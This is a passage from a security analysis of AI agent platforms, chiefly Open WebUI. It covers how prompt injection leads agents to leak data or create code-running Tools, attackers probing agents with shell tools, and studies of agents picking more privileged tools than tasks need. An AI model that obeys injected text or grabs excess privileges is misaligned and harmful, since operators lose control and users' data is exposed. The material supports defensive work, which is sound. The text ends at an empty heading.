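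Newer models are much harder to deceive than GPT-4o was. In a live test by Shavit, GPT-5.2 ignored the injected instruction in all 20 runs, which left nothing for a defence to improve. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He would like to believe that the problem is solved but isn't ready to say so. These results suggest that restricting tools now prevents fewer successful injections than the table implies. A missing tool still stops a salesperson who deliberately asks for something they shouldn't have, a request the model may have no reason to refuse.

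### Harmful combinations

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can search a user's mail and fetch web pages can leak the mail, even though both tools only read data. A web address can contain text, and fetching it sends that text to whoever runs the site. An injected instruction could make the agent find a password in the mail and then fetch a page whose address includes it.

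AgentDojo has a tool of this kind, `get_webpage`. The strictest version of Shavit's system limits arguments and the order of calls as well as the list of tools, and 2.0% of attacks reached a harmful step under it. The figure rose to 5.8% when he exempted `get_webpage` and the harmless lookups from the checks.

Agents are usually described as dangerous when they combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, often called the "lethal trifecta". Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa mention a reported attack on the GitHub setup that had all three. An instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user's token permitted each call. Information flowing to the wrong place seems to be a common problem in practice. Christodorescu and colleagues, in their survey of 11 real attacks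 on agents, list it as a cause more often than excessive privilege.

The callable-set bound covers combinations of tools, since the agent can do only what some sequence of permitted calls can do. But an administrator who reviews tools one at a time won't see what they can do in sequence. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a rule for whole sessions, under which an agent that has read both untrusted content and sensitive data can't acquire a tool that sends information out. The rule applies even if the agent has since given up the tools it used for reading, because the data is still in its context. They have not yet tested how well the rule works, and it would block some useful tasks, such as reading a customer's email, looking up their account and replying.

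### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent can also misuse a broad set of tools when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose a powerful tool when a modest one would do. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools that can each complete it. Three of the tools have ordinary privileges and three have more than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or it can bypass the checks by writing directly to the database.

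Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models turned to high-privilege tools more often when the researchers had the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, which more privilege would not fix. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed.

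Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce unnecessary high-privilege choices. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful behaviour on a safety test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since nobody in these scenarios asks for anything harmful. Training aimed specifically at reducing these choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

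Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the same scenarios with eight models to test whether it helps to add a short label to each tool's description showing how powerful the tool is, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For the large open model Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of premature high-privilege choices fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of this improvement came from the model delaying its use of the powerful tool. It tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the powerful one, although a second attempt at any ordinary tool would have worked. It completed 21.5% of the scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. With both the labels and an explicit instruction to use the least privilege necessary, it completed 51.1% without one.

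A model can also make few risky choices because it gives up early. In this second study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but it completed only about a fifth of the scenarios without labels or extra instructions. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An administrator would probably prefer that to an unlogged database change, but it leaves the user's task unfinished.

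Removing powerful tools from the set an agent can call has a more predictable effect than labels or instructions. An agent that can't write directly to the personnel database has to retry the normal system or give up, whatever its habits. Labels and instructions are useful for powerful tools that have to stay in the set because some tasks need them.

### Approval prompts

Approval prompts preserve more of an agent's usefulness than outright refusals do, but they depend on people reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives the widely repeated figure that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's engineers described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97%.

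A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern routine commands. In a more direct test by Anthropic, reported by the website Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that judges each command, stopped 89% of the same commands.

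Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the test to argue for making the classifier the default, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. The classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Removing the agent's command-line tool would have stopped them all, but it would also have stopped every useful command, so it is hardly an option for a coding agent. It is realistic for most people on a chat platform, who don't need to run commands on a server.

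Users seem attentive when the question is substantial. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This suggests asking for approval rarely, and for actions where a person can spot a problem that restricting the list of tools wouldn't prevent. For example, a user who sees "Pay $100 to Mallory" can notice that the recipient is wrong, but not if the prompt shows only the payment tool's name.

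## Why writing a tool amounts to shell access

A *shell* takes a typed command, has the operating system run it and prints the result. A person with a shell on a server can do anything the operating system lets that shell's account do, such as read files, start programs and connect to other machines. The author of an Open WebUI Tool gets the same powers because of how the server loads the tool's code.

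### From the editor to the processor

Suppose one of the four Tool Builders in the invented company writes a weather Tool with this outline:

```python
import requests

print("weather tool loaded")

class Tools:
    def get_weather(self, city: str) -> str:
        ...  # ask the weather service, return the forecast
```

Python reads a file from top to bottom and runs the `import` and `print` lines as it reaches them. At `def`, it only stores the indented lines under the name `get_weather`, and they run when something calls that function. Programmers call the lines outside any function or class *top-level code*.

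When the author clicks Save, the browser sends the text to the server, which then works through these steps:

1. It checks that the user may create Tools and that the Tool's identifier contains only letters, digits and underscores.
2. It reads a header at the top of the text. If the header lists extra Python packages, the server may install them.
3. It passes the text to `exec()`, a built-in Python function that runs text as a program. The top-level code runs now.
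4. It looks for a class named `Tools` and creates an object from it, which runs any set-up code in the class.
5. It works out the name, description and arguments of each function, which the model will later receive.
6. It saves the Tool in the database.

*Manage tools*, a guide to Open WebUI's programming interface, describes part of this as validating the module. This validation checks only that the text is working Python with a class of the right name.

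By step 3, no model has proposed a call, and nobody has shared the Tool or switched it on. The limits on what an agent can call therefore don't apply yet, and an approval prompt has no call to show. If the text has no `Tools` class, the server reports an error and saves nothing, but the top-level code has already run. An administrator who reads every saved Tool may still miss code that ran on the server, so they also have to check the server's log for failed loads.

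The server then keeps the loaded Tool in memory. It runs the text again when the code changes or when somebody first uses the Tool after a restart.

Each Tool gets its own Python module. This lets two Tools both define `get_weather` without a clash, but it does not isolate their code from the platform's. A Tool can import the same configuration and database functions that the platform uses, and the loader even rewrites some outdated `import` lines so that old Tools can still import the platform's code.

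The packages in step 2 are another way for code to run. "Export to Word", a plugin in the community library, lists four packages, including one that writes Word files. The server installs them by running pip, Python's standard installer, as a separate program under the server's own account. Some packages include a set-up script that runs during installation. The packages also go into the Python installation that the platform uses, so a Tool that needs a different version of a library can break unrelated features.

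The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that publishes software flaws, reported in *(0Day) Open WebUI PIP install_frontmatter_requirements Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) that the server didn't properly validate the list of packages to install before using it in a system command, so a signed-in user could run code as the server's account. The advisory now notes that the maintainers consider this intended. Operators can turn off package installation with a setting, and Open WebUI recommends this when running several copies of the server, because their installations can interfere with one another. Turning it off doesn't affect `exec()`.

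### What the code inherits

`exec()` runs the Tool's code inside the existing backend process. According to the security policy, the code has "the same access as the Open WebUI backend".

That access starts with an operating-system account. On Linux the most powerful account is root, which has user ID 0 and isn't restricted by ordinary file permissions. Most people run Open WebUI in a *container*, a set of processes that the Linux kernel gives its own view of files, network and other processes. Open WebUI's *Dockerfile*, the recipe for building that container, sets the user ID to 0 and includes a warning that "non-root configurations are untested". *Open WebUI Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, also describes root in a container as the default, so a weather Tool on a server with that default runs as root.

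The process also holds its environment variables. Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration* documents many of them, and they often include keys for model providers such as OpenAI. The most important is `WEBUI_SECRET_KEY`. When a user signs in, the server issues a token that identifies the account and adds a signature computed with this key. On later requests the server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the key can compute a valid signature for any account. The server also uses the key to encrypt some stored secrets, such as the tokens with which it signs in to MCP servers. If the operator doesn't choose a key, the server generates one, and the process still has to hold it.

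By default the platform keeps its records in a single SQLite database file. Open WebUI's *Open-WebUI Internal SQLite Database* lists user management, chat history and file storage among the file's contents, and places the file in a folder next to the users' uploads and the search index for their documents. Larger installations can use a separate database server, in which case the process holds the server's address and password. Either way, the platform has to read and write everybody's chats, so a Tool's code can too.

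The database also holds other people's Tools, so the author of another Tool can read the weather Tool's source and settings there, including any key they contain.

A tool's author can also reach other machines over the network. A chat server inside a company can usually connect to systems that are unreachable from the public internet, such as the ticket system or the staff directory. Some internal services accept any request from inside the network without a password.

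Finally, code in the process can change how the platform behaves for everyone else, because all users' requests pass through the same running program. Many legitimate plugins depend on this. One Tool in the community library generates descriptions of installed models and writes them to the platform's database. A plugin called User Disclaimer sets accounts to pending until their owners accept the terms of use, then restores their roles. User Disclaimer is a Function, but the server loads Tools in the same way and gives them the same access, so a Tool can change roles too.

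### What intruders took from three AI servers

Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at three kinds of AI server. Its investigators think the intruders probably got in through flaws in exposed software. None of them needed an administrator to grant a permission. But once their code was running inside the platforms, they were in much the same position as a tool author.

In one case, intruders attacked LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers and holds the keys for those providers. Microsoft first observed a program reading the gateway's environment variables and picking out entries with names like "token" and "password". These included the database's address and password, which the intruders used to log in and copy the gateway's model settings and the access keys it had issued. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves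 a way back in.

The second target, RAGFlow, is a platform for searching documents with a language model. The intruders altered its start-up code to load a small addition of their own, which sent them a copy of any model provider's key that someone entered on the settings page. Keeping keys out of the environment wouldn't have prevented this, since the platform handles each key as the user enters it. The change could also survive a restart. Deleting a malicious Tool from Open WebUI likewise doesn't undo what its code has already changed.

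The Kestra case is the closest to tool authoring. Kestra is a workflow program that runs tasks its users define. According to Microsoft, the intruders probably bypassed the login page and then defined a workflow that ran shell commands. They needed a flaw to get past the login, but after that they could use Kestra's own authoring feature.

Microsoft's three cases are good evidence of what an intruder does with access to an AI platform's process, though they can't show how common such attacks are, and Microsoft sells security products. The LiteLLM intruders went from the environment to the database, and a Tool's author could also look for keys in both.

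### What "equivalent" means

A checkbox on a settings page and a command line look nothing alike, so the claim that they are equivalent needs a definition. Write

$$P \succeq Q$$

if a person who holds permission $P$ can obtain everything that $Q$ gives, using only steps that the system allows. The last condition excludes bugs. A user who takes over a server through an unpatched flaw in the chat box has done something that the chat permission was never meant to include, and an update can stop it. No update to the weather Tool's editor can stop its author from running Python, short of changing what the permission is for.

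Security engineers often call $P$ "equivalent" to $Q$ when only this direction holds, because it is the one that matters to whoever grants $P$. For Open WebUI, both directions hold. Let $A$ be the right to write Tools, $S$ a shell under the backend process's account, and $M$ administration of the application. According to SUSE's *Configuring Open WebUI for AI Interaction*, $M$ includes control over users and system settings.

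**From authoring to a shell** ($A \succeq S$). A Tool can use Python's standard library to start other programs, which run under the same account as the Tool. It can return their output, so the author can read it in the chat. This is clumsier than a real terminal but gives the same access. Removing the shell program from the container wouldn't change much, because Python can open files and network connections by itself.

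**From a shell to administration** ($S \succeq M$). The backend's account can write to the database, which records each user's role. Someone with a shell can change their own role from user to administrator. They could also take the signing key and produce a token that the server accepts as an administrator's. Either route works, so protecting only the key or only the user table doesn't stop them.

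**From administration to authoring** ($M \succeq A$). An administrator passes the server's check for creating Tools immediately, as long as plugins are switched on.

The steps can follow one another, so they form a circle:

$$A \succeq S \succeq M \succeq A$$

Anyone with one of these permissions can obtain the other two. The invented company lists two administrators, but its four Tool Builders can also make themselves administrators. After the accident with the Staff group, all 202 people can do the same.

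Finer permissions inside the application therefore can't restrict someone who can write Tools. Suppose an administrator lets a Tool Builder write Tools but withholds Share Tools, and also turns on the setting that stops administrators from reading other people's chats. Open WebUI enforces both rules with checks in its own Python code, using records in its own database. The Tool Builder's code can bypass those checks by adding an access grant or reading the chats directly in the database. A stricter permission would have the same weakness, because it would also be a record in that database.

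Open WebUI keeps every saved version of a Tool, so colleagues can compare versions and restore an old one after a mistake. But code that can write to the platform's storage may also be able to alter this history and other records of past activity. A log is more reliable evidence if the server immediately sends each entry to another machine.

A rule can restrict a tool's author if something outside the Open WebUI process enforces it. For example, the kernel can refuse to open a file, and a ticket system can limit the server's key to one team's tickets. The author's code can't reach the file or the tickets without passing those checks, but it can bypass Open WebUI's own.

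The step from $A$ to $S$ also depends on the plugin code being unrestricted. *Plugin host integration* describes how Owncast, a live video server, runs plugins as sandboxed WebAssembly modules inside its own process. A plugin has only the permissions listed in its manifest and can reach the server only through a fixed set of functions. Writing an Owncast plugin is therefore not equivalent to shell access, unless one of those functions is too powerful or the sandbox has a flaw. OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents, is more like Open WebUI because it loads plugins into its process without a sandbox.

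Somebody who writes code for a tool on an external server, such as a weather server, gets the access of that server's process rather than Open WebUI's. That may be very little access, or it may be more than Open WebUI has if the external server holds a powerful key.

### Root in a container and root on the host

The maintainers of Open WebUI call the `workspace.tools` permission "root-equivalent" in their analysis of the withdrawn vulnerability record. The security policy describes it more accurately as "shell access to the server", because a shell's rights depend on the account it runs under. In the default container, a person who writes a tool gets root, but only inside the container.

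The configuration determines how much that differs from root on the *host*, the machine that runs the container. The developers of Seerr, a program for requesting films and series, explain that Docker can map root in a container to an ordinary account on the host. This mapping is off by default, and without it, they write, a container that starts as root "is simply running as root". The user ID is 0 in both places, but the process in the container has less power than root on the host, because Docker withholds many of root's privileges by default and the process can't see most of the host's files.

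Open WebUI's *Security Best Practices*, written for the company's separate terminal product, describes the default more favourably. It says a container has its own files and processes and can't access anything on the host unless the operator allows it. That is a fair description of normal operation, but the container and the host share one kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a process running as root in the container escape to the host.

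The container keeps a Tool's author away from other programs on the same machine, such as a payroll system. It does not protect the chats, uploaded documents and provider keys, because the platform needs all of them inside the container. If a company uses the machine only for Open WebUI, most of what an intruder would want is inside the container.

If the server runs as a non-root account, a tool's author can't change system files in the container or install system software. But the account must still be able to write to the database and use the keys, so an author with a shell can still gain administrative control of the application.

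Operators can also remove the barrier without noticing. *Mounting* a folder gives the container access to part of the host's file system, which is how the database survives when someone replaces the container. If the operator mounts a folder that holds the host's system settings, root in the container may be able to change them. *Security hardening*, a guide for software that deploys containers, lists the options that the software rejects for this reason. They include mounts of several system folders, "privileged" mode, and extra privileges that let a process mount file systems or inspect other processes.

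The list also covers the Docker socket, the file through which programs send instructions to Docker. Some operators mount it so that a program can start its own containers. Docker normally runs as root on the host and will, on request, start a container with any of the host's folders attached. A Tool's author who can reach the socket therefore has root on the host in practice. In the Kestra break-in, the intruders found a mounted socket and used it to read other containers' environment variables, which often hold passwords. Microsoft doesn't report that they took over the host that way.

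| How Open WebUI runs | The author's code runs as | Chats and keys in Open WebUI | Rest of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default container | Root in the container | Yes | No, barring an escape |
| Container with a non-root account | That account | Yes | No, barring an escape |
| Default container with the Docker socket mounted | Root in the container | Yes | Yes, as root |
| Directly on the host, without a container | The account that started the server | Yes | Whatever that account can reach |

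In all four rows, the right to write tools is equivalent to administering Open WebUI, as the third column shows. It is "root-equivalent", in the sense of giving control of the whole machine, only in the third row, and in the fourth if the operator started the server as root.

### Older permissions with the same property

Administrators have met this problem many times, usually with a permission that sounds more limited than it is. On Linux, a user normally needs root to give Docker instructions, but members of the `docker` group don't. Although the group's name suggests only permission to run containers, its members can use the Docker socket to attach the host's files to a container and change them as root. Docker's developers warn in their installation guide that the group grants root-level privileges.

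Linux also tries to divide root's power into about forty *capabilities*, so that a program can receive only the part it needs. This works well for some capabilities. A web server with the capability to use low-numbered network ports can do that and little else. But one capability lets a process switch to any user account, including root, and another lets it load code into the kernel, which controls the whole system. A program granted either one has all of root's power.

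PostgreSQL, a widely used database, is a closer match for Open WebUI. Its superusers can have the database server run programs on the machine. Since 2018, administrators have also been able to grant this ability separately, through a role called `pg_execute_server_program`. Someone with only that role can become a superuser by running a program under the database server's account, which owns all the database's files. The developers warn about this in the manual. In Open WebUI, the ability to run code likewise gives access to the server's account, and through it to administration of the application. PostgreSQL avoids one part of the problem, because its server will not start as root.

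Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, has a script console where administrators can run code inside the main server process. It used to have a separate Run Scripts permission, so an organisation could let somebody use the console without making them an administrator. But a script run there could read stored passwords or change the security settings. In 2017 the Jenkins developers published a security advisory about plugins that let organisations grant Run Scripts separately, and they later made Run Scripts part of the administrator permission.

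Open WebUI could do the same with `workspace.tools`. Keeping the permission separate has some practical value, because a Tool Builder who never sees the administration pages can't delete an account there by accident. But a company may then treat its Tool Builders as ordinary users when it decides how carefully to choose them, whether to require a second factor at sign-in, and how quickly to close their accounts when they leave. This is dangerous because anyone who steals a Tool Builder's password can get everything an administrator's password would give.

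## Other permissions that let someone run code

Six people at the invented company can write Tools: two administrators and four Tool Builders. That count covers only `workspace.tools`. Other permissions also let people put code on a server or have a model run it, and few have names that mention code.

### Importing, editing and installing

The Tools Import permission lets people add their own code, because they can write a Python file and then import it. The server code that accepts this permission on its own dates from May 2026. Mintlify's *Create Tool*, a page on the platform's API, gives the same rule, but the security policy of November 2026 mentions only `workspace.tools`.

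To be sure about their own version, administrators can give a test account only Tools Import and see whether it can save a Tool.

Since version 0.9.5, a write grant alone should no longer let someone change a Tool's code. The fix recommended in GCVE's entry would still let that person change the Tool's name, description and *valves*, which are settings, such as an API key or a web address, that a plugin shows as a form.

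Valves can matter as much as code. One Tool in Open WebUI's community library lets the model send commands to the platform's programming interface, and by default it also updates itself. Every six hours it checks a web address, set in a valve, for a newer version. The updates need an API key that can rewrite the Tool's code. Whoever controls the file at that address can change what runs on every server where the updates work, and whoever can edit the valve can point it at a different file. Neither person needs `workspace.tools`, and the code can change after an administrator has reviewed and saved it.

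Installing a community plugin requires the same rights as saving code typed by hand, and Open WebUI advises treating it "like running someone else's script as an administrator".

Version 0.13.0, released on 3 November 2026, added an on/off switch for each Tool, according to Releasebot's *Open WebUI Release Notes* (2026). A Tool that is off can't run in any chat. But anyone who can edit a Tool can use its switch, so if an administrator turns off a suspicious Tool, its author can turn it back on.

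### Functions and Pipelines

Only administrators can create Functions, which have the same access as Tools. Open WebUI points out that the list of administrators is therefore also the list of people who can run code on the server.

Organisations may not think of the administrator role as permission to run code. A company might give it to a help-desk employee just to approve new accounts, and the employee can then install a Function that reads everybody's chats. The first time they save a new Function, they have to acknowledge a warning that it will run code on the server. The warning may prevent an accident, but it won't stop somebody who means to do harm.

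Pipelines are another way to extend Open WebUI with Python. They run in a separate server program, which an administrator can connect to the platform and load with code. Anyone who has that program's API key can also add code to it, without an Open WebUI account. Whoever writes a pipeline effectively has shell access to the Pipelines server. The code doesn't automatically have access to Open WebUI's database, but it can read every message the platform sends through the pipeline and any provider keys stored on the Pipelines server.

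### Tool servers that start as local commands

A platform can connect to an MCP server over the network or start the server as a program on its own machine. In the second case, the connection settings include the command that starts the server, so a user who can fill in an "Add MCP server" form may be able to run any program that the platform's account can run.

Open WebUI avoids this by supporting only MCP servers that it reaches over HTTP. People who want to use a local server usually run it behind a proxy called MCPO, which starts the server's command and offers its tools over the network. Anyone who can edit MCPO's configuration can run commands where MCPO runs. Those commands can reach Open WebUI's files if the operator has installed both programs in one container under the same account, but not if MCPO has its own container.

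Attackers already use this route on other platforms. The security company Wiz runs *honeypots*, servers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on LiteLLM, the gateway that also featured in Microsoft's investigation. LiteLLM lets people test an MCP server's settings before saving them, and the test ran whatever command the settings contained. Attackers submitted settings for a fake server, with a command that installed cryptocurrency-mining software and then answered like a normal MCP server, so the test appeared to succeed.

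Wiz warns that any program that tests MCP settings by running the command has the same weakness if an attacker can reach the test. Validating the command gives limited protection because the platform has to run some command for the feature to work. An operator can allow only familiar programs, but many MCP servers start through a package runner such as `npx`, which downloads and runs the package named in its arguments. Limiting who can fill in the form is more reliable, but LiteLLM's users couldn't rely on that because attackers could combine this flaw with another one to run commands without signing in.

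### Tools that accept code

Some tools take code as an argument and run it. A code interpreter runs Python that the model has written, for instance to draw a chart, and a shell tool runs commands. For such tools, the difference between the right to use and the right to author mostly disappears. If $U_t$ is the right to use tool $t$, and $S_t$ is a shell in the place where $t$ runs, then

$$U_t \succeq S_t$$

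whenever $t$ accepts arbitrary code. The user doesn't write the code personally, but they can ask the model to write it or give the model a program to run unchanged. Someone who injects text into the conversation can try the same thing without an account.

A tool can let someone run code without appearing to. The example on Mintlify's page about creating Tools is a calculator that passes its one argument, an expression, to `eval()`, a built-in Python function that evaluates any Python expression, not just arithmetic. Like every Tool, the calculator runs in the backend process. If an administrator copied the example and made it public, every signed-in user could run Python there through the model, even though the permissions page would still show `workspace.tools` as off for all of them.

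Open WebUI's own Code Interpreter is on by default for ordinary users. It is less dangerous than the calculator because, in the default configuration, the Python runs inside the user's browser. Operators who need more Python packages or longer computations can connect it to a Jupyter server, where the code runs under that server's account. If all users share one Jupyter server, one user's code may be able to read files left by another's.

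Open WebUI can also connect chats to Open Terminal, a separate program that gives the model a full shell, normally in its own container. Version 0.13.0 added a desktop and a browser that the user and the model can both control. Open Terminal is meant to provide shell access, so the operator's main decision is what the shell can reach. A container that holds only a user's project is fairly safe, but one that holds the company's deployment keys is not, however well it is separated from the chat server.

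| Route | Who has it by default | Where the code runs | Same access as Open WebUI's backend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing a Tool | Administrators | Backend process | Yes |
| Editing a Tool's code | Administrators; editors who may also author | Backend process | Yes |
| Creating a Function | Administrators | Backend process | Yes |
| Adding a pipeline | Administrators; holders of the Pipelines key | Pipelines server | No, if it runs separately |
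| Local MCP command through MCPO | Whoever edits MCPO's configuration | Where MCPO runs | No, if it runs separately |
| Code Interpreter, default | All users | The user's browser | No |
| Code Interpreter with Jupyter | All users, once an administrator connects it | Jupyter server | No, if it runs separately |
| A Tool that evaluates its argument | Everyone who can use that Tool | Backend process | Yes |

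### Prompts aimed at shell tools

Wiz's honeypots also recorded attackers probing deployments of LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED for AI agents with shell tools. According to Wiz, the attackers sent prompts designed to make the agent run a command on the operating system. They didn't expect to see the output, so the command made the server look up an address under a domain they controlled. If the lookup arrived, they knew the agent had a shell tool and had used it. Each address contained an identifier, so they could tell which target had responded. Wiz calls this "blind prompt injection".

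After confirming that commands ran, the attackers fetched further instructions from Pastebin, a text-sharing site. This kept the harmful part out of the application's logs. In successful sessions, they finished by installing a cryptocurrency miner.

Wiz never captured the prompts, however. It inferred what they probably contained from published examples and the programs the servers started. At least some of the successes could have happened without a model. The miner was in a folder belonging to Node-RED, a workflow automation program that can run system commands itself and has no login by default, so an attacker could have run commands through it directly. Wiz also doesn't report how many attempts succeeded, or that any Open WebUI server ran a command.

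The findings are therefore good evidence that attackers search for agents with shell access, but weaker evidence of how often models obey those attackers. If an instance lets strangers open accounts, an attacker doesn't need to hide the instruction, because they can sign up and ask the agent to run a command.

### Agents that can write tools

Since version 0.13.0 of Open WebUI, a model that supports native function calling can create a private Tool in a user's workspace when that user asks for one. According to Releasebot, the feature is available to administrators and users with permission to create Tools. It "can be turned off per model", which suggests that it is on by default.

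The change doesn't give the permission to any more people, but it lets a model that reads web pages, emails and files create Tools using the permission of the person it is working for. Suppose a Tool Builder asks the model to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions to create a Tool. If the model follows them, the server confirms that the Tool Builder has permission and loads the code, which immediately runs anything at the top level. Making the Tool private doesn't prevent this, because it only limits who can use the Tool after the code has loaded.

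The agent's callable set now includes a tool that can do anything the backend process can do, so removing `delete_ticket` from the set no longer guarantees that tickets are safe. Administrators are the most exposed because they pass the permission check automatically, and many of them presumably use the same account for everyday chats.

Agents can also get this power from outside. PolicyLayer's *Open WebUI MCP Server Tools* catalogues an MCP server that lets an agent operate Open WebUI through 82 tools. PolicyLayer, a company that sells a gateway for checking agents' tool calls, puts 35 of them in the category Read, 27 in Write, 17 in Destructive and 3 in Execute. At least six can lead to code in the backend process:

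| Tool | Category | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `create_tool` | Execute | Add a Tool with any Python code |
| `create_function` | Execute | Add a Function with any Python code |
| `update_tool` | Write | Replace a Tool's code |
| `update_function` | Write | Replace a Function's code |
| `update_user_role` | Write | Make an account an administrator |
| `add_user_to_group` | Write | Put an account in a group that may author |

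PolicyLayer's *create_function* describes the tool as effectively a way to run code remotely. In its entry for `create_tool`, PolicyLayer argues that the category Write "would be too lenient" for something that registers executable code. This is right, but it applies equally to `update_tool`, which the catalogue puts under Write. A company that blocked Execute and allowed Write would stop its agent from adding a Tool but let it rewrite the weather Tool. PolicyLayer's recommended rule for `create_tool` includes a limit on calls per minute, which helps little when one malicious Tool is enough to do harm.

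Open WebUI still checks the permissions of the account whose API key the MCP server uses. An agent with an ordinary user's key can't create a Tool or promote anybody, but one with an administrator's key can do everything in the table, and so can anyone whose written instructions it follows. People who set up such a server to automate user management are likely to give it an administrator's key, because the user-management tools don't work without one.

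Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists another server that offers tool creation, through `create_tool`. Glama rates the tool's description 1 out of 5 for usage guidance because it leaves out when to use the tool and what has to be in place first. The description wouldn't help a model choose between `create_tool` and a safer alternative.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

Version 0.13.0 also lets a model delegate work to other models, for example research to one and coding to another. Suppose an administrator turns off Tool creation for the research model, because it reads web pages, and leaves it on for the coding model, which never does. If the research model can give the coding model a task, text from a web page may reach the coding model as a request from the research model. Unless Open WebUI withholds Tool creation from models doing delegated work, the page's author could reach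 the backend process this way. The same release raised the limit on rounds of tool calls in one response from 256 to 1,024 and removed the default limits on delegated work, so models can do more before a person looks at the result.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before anybody exploits them. The method models agents as a network, in which one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, such as a queue or a shared document, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. The coding model's ability to create Tools would count towards the research model's effective autonomy.

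In one of the paper's examples, one agent requests the release of a restricted item and a second agent approves or denies the request. The first agent can't approve anything, but it writes the evidence that the second agent reads, so it may be able to manipulate the decision and then collect the item. A reviewer who looked at each agent's permissions separately would probably approve both.

Counting every possible influence would produce far too many warnings, so Parisel keeps only those between actions that are far apart in the organisation. The distance between two actions $a$ and $b$ is

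$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In the example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top, so $D = 1$. With $F = 1.75$, the distance is $1.75/8$, or about 0.22, which just reaches the threshold for a warning. Two resources in the same office of the Finance department have $D = 3$ and a distance of about 0.014, well below it.

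This is a theory with a worked example, and Parisel hasn't tested it on a real company's agents. The method overestimates the danger by design, since influence over an agent doesn't mean control of it. For Open WebUI, though, it could underestimate the danger, because its distance measure depends on where resources are and ignores how much damage an action can do. Notes and Tools on one chat server would be close together, so the method might not flag an agent that writes notes read by a Tool-writing agent. A company using it would have to set a low threshold or treat Tool creation as a special case.

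### n8n, Langflow, Flowise and LibreChat

The maintainers of Open WebUI compare its Tools to Code nodes in n8n, a workflow program, and to cells in a Jupyter notebook. All three are meant to run code that users write, but they differ in who may write it and what it can access.

In n8n, anyone who can edit a workflow can add a Code node. There is no separate permission like `workspace.tools`, so an organisation that lets people automate their own work also lets them run code. But n8n does more to contain that code. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, moved the code by default into a *task runner*, a process separate from the main server, and stopped it from reading the server's environment variables. It also disabled the node that runs system commands. The separation is only partial in the simplest set-up, where the task runner uses the same operating-system account as n8n.

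Langflow, a visual editor for building agents, is much more open. Its building blocks are Python code that users can rewrite in the editor and that runs in Langflow's server process. Wiz lists Langflow among the AI programs that ship without authentication, so anyone who finds a default installation on the internet can write code that runs on its server.

Flowise, a similar editor, is on the same list, although it has required an account since version 3.0.1, released in 2025. Wiz may have meant older installations, which are still common. Flowise's users can write JavaScript tools, which run in a sandbox. They can also add MCP servers that start as local commands, and those run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox alone does not protect an organisation.

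LibreChat, a self-hosted chat platform like Open WebUI, has no editor in which users write code for the server. Operators define local MCP commands in a configuration file, and they must connect a separate service to run the code interpreter. But until version 0.8.2, LibreChat didn't check what kind of MCP server a user was adding, so any signed-in user could supply a local command, which ran as root in LibreChat's container.

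| Platform | Who can add code | Where it runs | Relevant default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Administrators; users with an authoring permission | Backend process | Authoring off for ordinary users |
| n8n (since 2.0) | Anyone who can edit a workflow | Task runner | System-command node off |
| Langflow | Anyone who can edit a flow | Server process | No login |
| Flowise (since 3.0.1) | Anyone who can edit a flow | Sandbox; server for local MCP commands | Login required |
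| LibreChat (since 0.8.2) | The operator | Server, for local MCP commands | Code interpreter not connected |

Three platforms let users write code in an editor and, by design, run it without a sandbox or a separate process, if n8n's older versions count as the third. Open WebUI has the most cautious default of the three. But once an administrator grants the permission, Open WebUI is weaker than n8n with its task runner, which would still block the code's access to some things.

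More detailed permissions don't necessarily help with this. In the scheme Infosys describes for its Agent Foundry platform, each department's roles have separate permissions to view, create, update, delete and execute tools. An administrator can let someone update tools but not create them. If the tools contain unrestricted code, that person can still replace a harmless tool with their own program.

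## How people without the permission have reached code execution

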